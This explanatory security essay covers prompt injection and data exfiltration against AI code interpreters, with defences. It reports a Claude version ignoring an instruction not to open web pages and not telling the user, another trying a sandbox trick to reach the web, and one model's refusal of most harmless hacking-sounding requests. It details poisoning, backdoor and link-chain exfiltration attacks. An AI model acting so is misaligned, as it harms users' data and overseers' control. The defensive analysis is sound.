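Ba and colleagues tested two open-source interpreters. OpenInterpreter gives a model direct, unfiltered access to the computer's command line. OpenCodeInterpreter checks the code's syntax tree for forbidden operations, then runs the code in a sandbox. The researchers tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini on OpenInterpreter, and three smaller models built for OpenCodeInterpreter. They also ran GPT-3.5-Turbo on OpenCodeInterpreter for comparison.

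The table gives average results for requests in ordinary English, with 750 tests for each attack on each combination of model and interpreter.

| Attack | How the tests simulated it | Succeeded | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | A forged chat history in which the assistant had obeyed a harmful request and received praise | 73.3% | 12.5% |
| Indirect prompt injection | Harmful material in place of the model's code or the code's output | 71.8% | 12.4% |
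| Direct prompt injection | A harmful request in the user's message | 59.4% | 14.0% |
| Prompt-based backdoor | A hidden rule in the developer's instructions, set off by a certain word | 20.3% | 6.1% |

Overall, 56.3% of the attacks succeeded. The backdoor's average success rate was low, but it ranged from 0% for one of the small models to 59.3% for GPT-4o. The small models mostly failed to follow the hidden rule, which is not much of a defense. To plant such a rule, an attacker must control the developer's instructions, as the builder of a malicious GPT does.

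Ba and colleagues conclude that attacks through trusted material, such as tool output and chat history, are much stronger than direct requests, but their method weakens this conclusion for indirect injection. On OpenCodeInterpreter, the tests replaced the model's code with harmful code just before it ran, so the model had no chance to refuse. The 76.5% success rate there measures what the interpreter's filter and sandbox let through. On OpenInterpreter, the model had to read the planted material and act on it, as it would with a poisoned spreadsheet. Indirect injection succeeded 65.5% of the time, barely more often than direct injection at 64.7%.

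In tests with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a filtered and sandboxed interpreter lowered the overall attack success rate only slightly, from 63.2% on OpenInterpreter to 60.0% on OpenCodeInterpreter. The success rate of memory poisoning fell from 87.1% to 66.9%, but the backdoor worked more often. The filter was also easier to get past when an attacker described the harmful program step by step in English. Across all attacks, such descriptions succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for ready-made code.

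Ba and colleagues also suggest that more capable models can be easier to attack because they follow instructions better. Their evidence from direct injection is a success rate of 70.3% against GPT-4o and 67.5% against GPT-3.5-Turbo, a gap small enough to be chance. GPT-5-mini, the newest model they tested, had the lowest overall attack success rate at 48.0% and refused far more often than the other two OpenAI models. These models are all now out of date.

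CIBER is weaker evidence about file theft than its rates suggest. It counts an attack as successful if the harmful action happens inside the container, even if no data reaches an attacker. One of the tasks is to list the files in a folder, which OpenAI treats as a normal use of ChatGPT's sandbox. Neither interpreter it tested is hosted by a chat assistant's provider, and the tests gave the attacker a forged history or direct control over output, which someone who can only send the user a Word document wouldn't have. Gray Swan's 0.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 comes from a newer model and a different set of attacks, so it can't be combined with CIBER's rates to estimate how often an uploaded spreadsheet would leak.

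## Defences that rely on the model and defences that do not

A provider can protect an uploaded spreadsheet by training the model to ignore planted instructions, or by blocking the connection that would send the spreadsheet out. Training fails if the model follows the instructions anyway, but the block still works in that case as long as the software enforcing it has no flaw.

Safeguards that depend on judgement include the model's refusals, a developer's written instructions, and classifiers, which are separate models that flag suspicious text. Software enforces other safeguards, including network filters, file permissions and the sandbox itself.

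Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports its tests of the model, gives an example of a defence that relies on the model and one that does not. Both come from monitoring how new models behave when Anthropic's own staff use them, where attempts to get around restrictions appeared in less than 0.01% of responses. In the first, a nearly finished version of Opus 5 had instructions not to open web pages through the command line. It reasoned that the rule didn't apply, opened them anyway and didn't tell the user. In the second, an earlier version tried to search the web from inside a sandbox, using a trick similar to one that another Claude model had exploited during training. This sandbox lacked the weakness that the trick relied on, so its network block stopped the request. The block would have failed only if Anthropic had left the weakness in place, whereas the instruction depended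 on the model following it.

### Refusal tests from 2024

Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, tested whether models would help a user attack the interpreter they were connected to. The researchers, who worked at Meta, wrote 500 prompts, 100 for each of five kinds of abuse:

- escaping from the container;
- gaining higher privileges;
- attacking other systems from the sandbox;
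- keeping a harmful program running after a break-in;
- deceiving people, for instance with phishing emails.

A second model read each answer and judged whether the first had complied. On average, the models complied with 35% of the requests, and individual models ranged from 13% to 47%.

Nobody ran the code, partly to avoid the danger. A program written to escape from a container may not work, so the 35% measures the models' willingness to write the code, much as CIRCLE later measured willingness to write wasteful code.

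Three months later, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) used the same prompts on newer models in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*. Meta's Llama 3 405B produced malicious code 1% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo 0.8%. When the researchers added Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta had trained to recognise interpreter abuse among other things, the rate for Llama 3 405B fell to zero. But they sent each prompt only as written, whereas an attacker would rephrase one that was refused. They expected real attackers to find ways past both the model and the classifier.

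Refusals can also block legitimate work. Bhatt and colleagues measured how often models refused harmless requests that sounded like hacking. Several models refused fewer than 15%, but Code Llama 70B refused 70%. Such a model would be of little use to an engineer testing their own company's server.

All these models are long out of date, so the percentages are not evidence about current ones. Both papers' advice to put a hardened sandbox first and treat refusals as an additional layer is less dated. Wan and colleagues add that refusals slow attackers down and can alert security staff to an attack in progress, which is useful even if the attacker eventually succeeds.

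### Resistance to planted instructions in 2026

Recent system cards concentrate on prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party rather than the user. Results are much better than a year earlier. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports two of Anthropic's figures for Opus 5, and the system card reports a third test. The score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, from Cross (2026), *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, is assumed to be the share of attacks the model resisted.

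| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios for an agent using a web browser | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's test without added safeguards | 3.70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same test | 31.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same test | 29.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | The same test | 0.93% |
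| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | 2.87% |

The tests differ too much for anyone to rank OpenAI's model against Anthropic's. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5 failed about 30 times as often as Sonnet 5, so a customer can't assume that a more capable model is safer to use on strangers' documents. Anthropic's safety classifiers also sometimes route requests for Opus 5 to Opus 4.8, which followed far more of the planted instructions in the same test.

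The 0% also needs some care, because a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still pass 129 independent trials without a failure about 5% of the time. An attacker can also write something that the testers didn't think of. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 2026) explains that the company's latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests, so OpenAI trained a model to attack its other models and find weaknesses that the tests missed. Near-perfect scores on an old test may therefore mean mainly that the test is no longer hard enough.

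Resisting instructions injected by third parties and refusing malicious users are separate skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when tested on programming and computer use without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products. The card also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions, at least in some circumstances.

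### Whether a filter that sometimes fails is worth having

Willison objects to all such figures because attackers will look for whatever still gets through. The security expert Bruce Schneier, whom Willison (2025) quoted, went further in August 2025, writing, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection.

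The arithmetic of repeated attempts supports them. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, a hundred attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that recognises a trick once will often recognise it again. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. Had the attempts been independent, success by the 200th would have been nearly certain. With safeguards on, 57.1% still succeeded by the 200th attempt, which is far too many for the safeguards to count as a security boundary. In a restricted programming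 environment, the same attacks failed all 200 times.

Defences are layered because several imperfect filters together let much less through than one. In Anthropic's tests of browser use, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards around it. Meta's Prompt Guard, a small classifier that Wan and colleagues released for scanning documents, caught 71.4% of indirect injections while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless texts. If it failed independently of a model that falls for 3.7% of attacks, about 1.1% would get past both. But their failures are probably correlated, because wording that gets past one language model tends to get past another.

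Model-based filters and network rules suit different decisions. Filters reduce the number of victims, and they are sometimes the only protection available, since a network rule cannot detect a false total. But providers should not rely on filters to decide whether a sandbox that holds private files gets an open connection. If a provider relaxes a network rule because its new model scores 0% on a test, an attacker no longer has to break the rule and can keep trying to get past the model.

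### Binding outgoing traffic to the user's account

Account-bound egress allows a request only if it uses the session user's account. Anthropic built this into Cowork after researchers showed that code could upload files to a stranger's account.

The rule has to be tailored to each service. Even a request from the right account can have an unwanted effect, so Cowork's proxy also blocks some request settings. GitHub and npm identify accounts differently, so each would need a separate check, and a website with a public form may accept data without an account.

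Data can also leak through the user's own account. If code can write to the user's GitHub account, it can put a private file in a public project, where the attacker can read it. The filter would therefore have to restrict what the code does in the account, for example by allowing only downloads. Most of the work falls on the provider, which has to maintain these checks and read its customers' traffic. Users with separate work and home accounts would also be limited, because code could reach only one of them.

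### A fetch tool that opens only known addresses

Claude's tool for opening web pages accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, not ones the model composed. When the tool reached developers in September 2025, Willison noted that the rule also excluded addresses printed by code in a sandbox. Otherwise a script could write private data, such as sales figures, into an address and print it for the model to open.

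Ayush Paul got around this rule with a page of links, one for each letter, because an attacker can learn a letter from which link the model chooses. With a link for each digit, five visits would reveal a five-digit salary. By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped the chat assistant's tool from following such links.

An attacker who owns several pages in a list of search results could still learn a little from which one Claude opens, though far less than from a chain of links. Developers can also weaken the rule. Many applications paste emails or documents into the message they send on the user's behalf, and the tool then treats any address in that text as one the user supplied. Willison considers a list of permitted sites much stronger, provided none of them can store or forward data for an attacker.

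Because of the July repair, Claude can no longer go from a report's contents page to a chapter by itself. The user has to paste in the chapter's address, or the search tool has to find it.

### Credentials that never enter the sandbox

Credential injection lets a script use a paid service while the key stays on the host. *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Let Malicious AI Agent Kits Steal Developers' API Keys* (Faisal, 2026) describes how this works in Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs programming agents in microVMs. The agent sends a request with a placeholder in place of the key. Software outside the microVM replaces the placeholder with the real key only if the request is going to an approved destination.

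In November 2026, that last condition turned out to be missing for some requests. Docker lets developers install kits, which are ready-made agent configurations from third parties. A developer approves a kit's use of a service such as OpenAI or GitHub, and Docker records which addresses may receive the key. Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026) reports that Docker didn't enforce those addresses when it inserted keys for third-party kits, and checked only that the developer had approved the service at some point.

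Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, written by the researcher who found the flaw, describes the resulting attack. An attacker publishes a harmless kit, waits for developers to approve it, and then releases an update that names a different destination. Docker's own software would send the real key there without requiring new approval. The log recorded only that Docker had allowed a connection, not that it had added a key, so a developer who checked it would have seen nothing odd.

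The flaw affected 13 services and dated from version 0.43.0. Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. According to IT之家's *请升级：Docker沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响OpenAI、GitHub等AI服务* (2026), keys now go only to the destinations a developer has approved for them, and Docker treats an approval without a destination as missing. Upgrading doesn't protect a key that has already been stolen, so SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises developers to review their old approvals and replace their keys if anything looks suspicious.

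Docker rated the severity 5.6 out of 10 and Endor Labs rated it 8.2. Docker's score fits the conditions for the attack, since the victim must have approved a kit and then run the altered version. Endor Labs' score better fits the possible damage, particularly if the stolen key is a GitHub key that opens a company's private code. The design is still sound, because without it a malicious kit could have read the key from the sandbox without waiting for an update or exploiting any flaw.

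Injection protects the key from theft but not from misuse, so the software that adds the key still has to check what each request would do.

### Asking the user first

An approval step relies partly on software, which reliably stops and waits, and partly on a person, who often decides in a hurry. Anthropic found a high approval rate among Claude Code users. This doesn't prove carelessness by itself, because most requests are harmless and deserve approval, but the decline in those users' attention is more worrying.

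If an assistant requests approval 50 times a day and one request in a thousand is an attack, the user would meet an attack about once in 20 days, after nearly a thousand harmless prompts had trained them to click "approve". Reducing the number of prompts helps more than making their wording sterner. A provider could let code run freely inside a closed sandbox and request approval only when data is about to leave, showing the data and its destination. An office worker can answer "Send payroll.xlsx to this address?", unlike a request to approve 40 lines of Python.

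Exemptions and old approvals undermine the approval step even when users are attentive. Researchers used Copilot Cowork's apparently harmless exemption for emails to the user's own inbox to leak links to files. Docker's users approved one destination, and their approval then covered another. An approval should therefore apply only to the exact action that the user saw, and lapse if any part of it changes. Approval does little to protect a user whom an attacker has already deceived, as in Anthropic's exercise with the fake setup instructions, because that user wants the action to go ahead.

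### Tracking where data came from

Developers largely solved SQL injection by sending the database the command and the user's text separately, so that the text can never become part of the command. A language model has no such separation. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that builds one around the model. CaMeL handles a request in four steps.

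1. A first model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of the steps needed. It never reads the files or web pages involved.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and returns only the item that the program needs, such as a date or an email address.
3. A special interpreter runs the program. It attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may see it.
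4. Before any action with outside effects, the interpreter compares the labels with a policy, and blocks the action or requests the user's approval if they conflict.

An instruction hidden in a document can reach the second model but can't add a step to the program. It also can't redirect private data to a stranger, because the label on the data doesn't permit that recipient. On AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for testing agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with these guarantees, while the same kind of system without protection completed 84%. That is a modest loss in return for a guarantee, but CaMeL can't do some tasks at all. For example, if a user writes "do what this email asks", the steps depend on the email, which the first model isn't allowed to read.

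CaMeL doesn't guarantee true answers, because the second model can still return a false date from a document that contains one. Someone also has to write the policies, and if a policy is too strict, the user again has to approve requests constantly.

A hosted interpreter can't adopt CaMeL's design unchanged, because CaMeL's interpreter accepts only a small part of Python and tracks every value through it. A label would be lost as soon as the data entered pandas or a Bash command. A provider could instead attach one label to the whole sandbox. Once a session held both a private file and a document from outside, the provider's software would close the network for the rest of the session. This is crude and would prevent users from downloading more packages, but it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Files that leave the sandbox should also keep the label, because programs outside it may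 later trust what the code wrote.

### A payroll spreadsheet beside a downloaded survey

Suppose a payroll manager uploads a spreadsheet listing the names, job titles, salaries and bank details of 40 employees. The manager also gives the assistant a salary survey downloaded from the web and asks who is underpaid. The survey contains a hidden instruction for the model to send the spreadsheet to a stranger.

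| Safeguard | What it stops here | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's resistance | Most versions of the hidden text | The versions that the model obeys | A harmless survey occasionally refused |
| Closed network, including DNS | Code that sends the spreadsheet directly | The fetch tool and connected apps | No new packages during the analysis |
| Account-bound egress | An upload to the stranger's account at a permitted service | Permitted sites without such a check | A separate check for each service |
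| Restricted fetch tool | Salaries written into a web address | Small leaks through the choice of page | No following the survey's links to its appendix |
| Credentials outside the sandbox | Theft of the payroll system's password | Harmful requests that the system accepts | More software to run and keep correct |
| Approval before sending | A transfer that the manager finds strange | A transfer that looks routine | Interruptions |
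| Tracking the source of data | The survey deciding who receives the salaries | False figures in the survey | Some tasks that no longer work |

For this task, a closed network provides most of the protection and barely limits the assistant, because the survey is already in the sandbox and pandas is preinstalled. Account-bound egress adds little if the network is closed, but it becomes worthwhile when the manager also wants the assistant to fetch newer surveys. Credentials matter only if the assistant connects to the payroll system.

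No rule in the table protects against false figures in the survey, or against hidden text that leads the model to misreport the survey's figures. If the survey understates the going rate for drivers by 20%, the underpaid drivers will look well paid. The manager can reduce the risk from hidden text by splitting the job into two conversations. In the first, which has no private files and no access to earlier chats, the assistant turns the survey into a table of job titles and median salaries. The manager checks the result against the survey, which takes a few minutes for 15 job titles, and takes only that table to the second conversation with the spreadsheet.

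The hidden text then stays in the first conversation, unless the attacker has fitted an instruction into a job title, which the manager would notice. Two sandboxes cost $0.06 at OpenAI's lowest price. The manager can no longer ask about the survey's text and the salaries together, for example about how the survey counts overtime. The manager can also leave names and bank details out of the second conversation, because a row number is enough to match each result to an employee.
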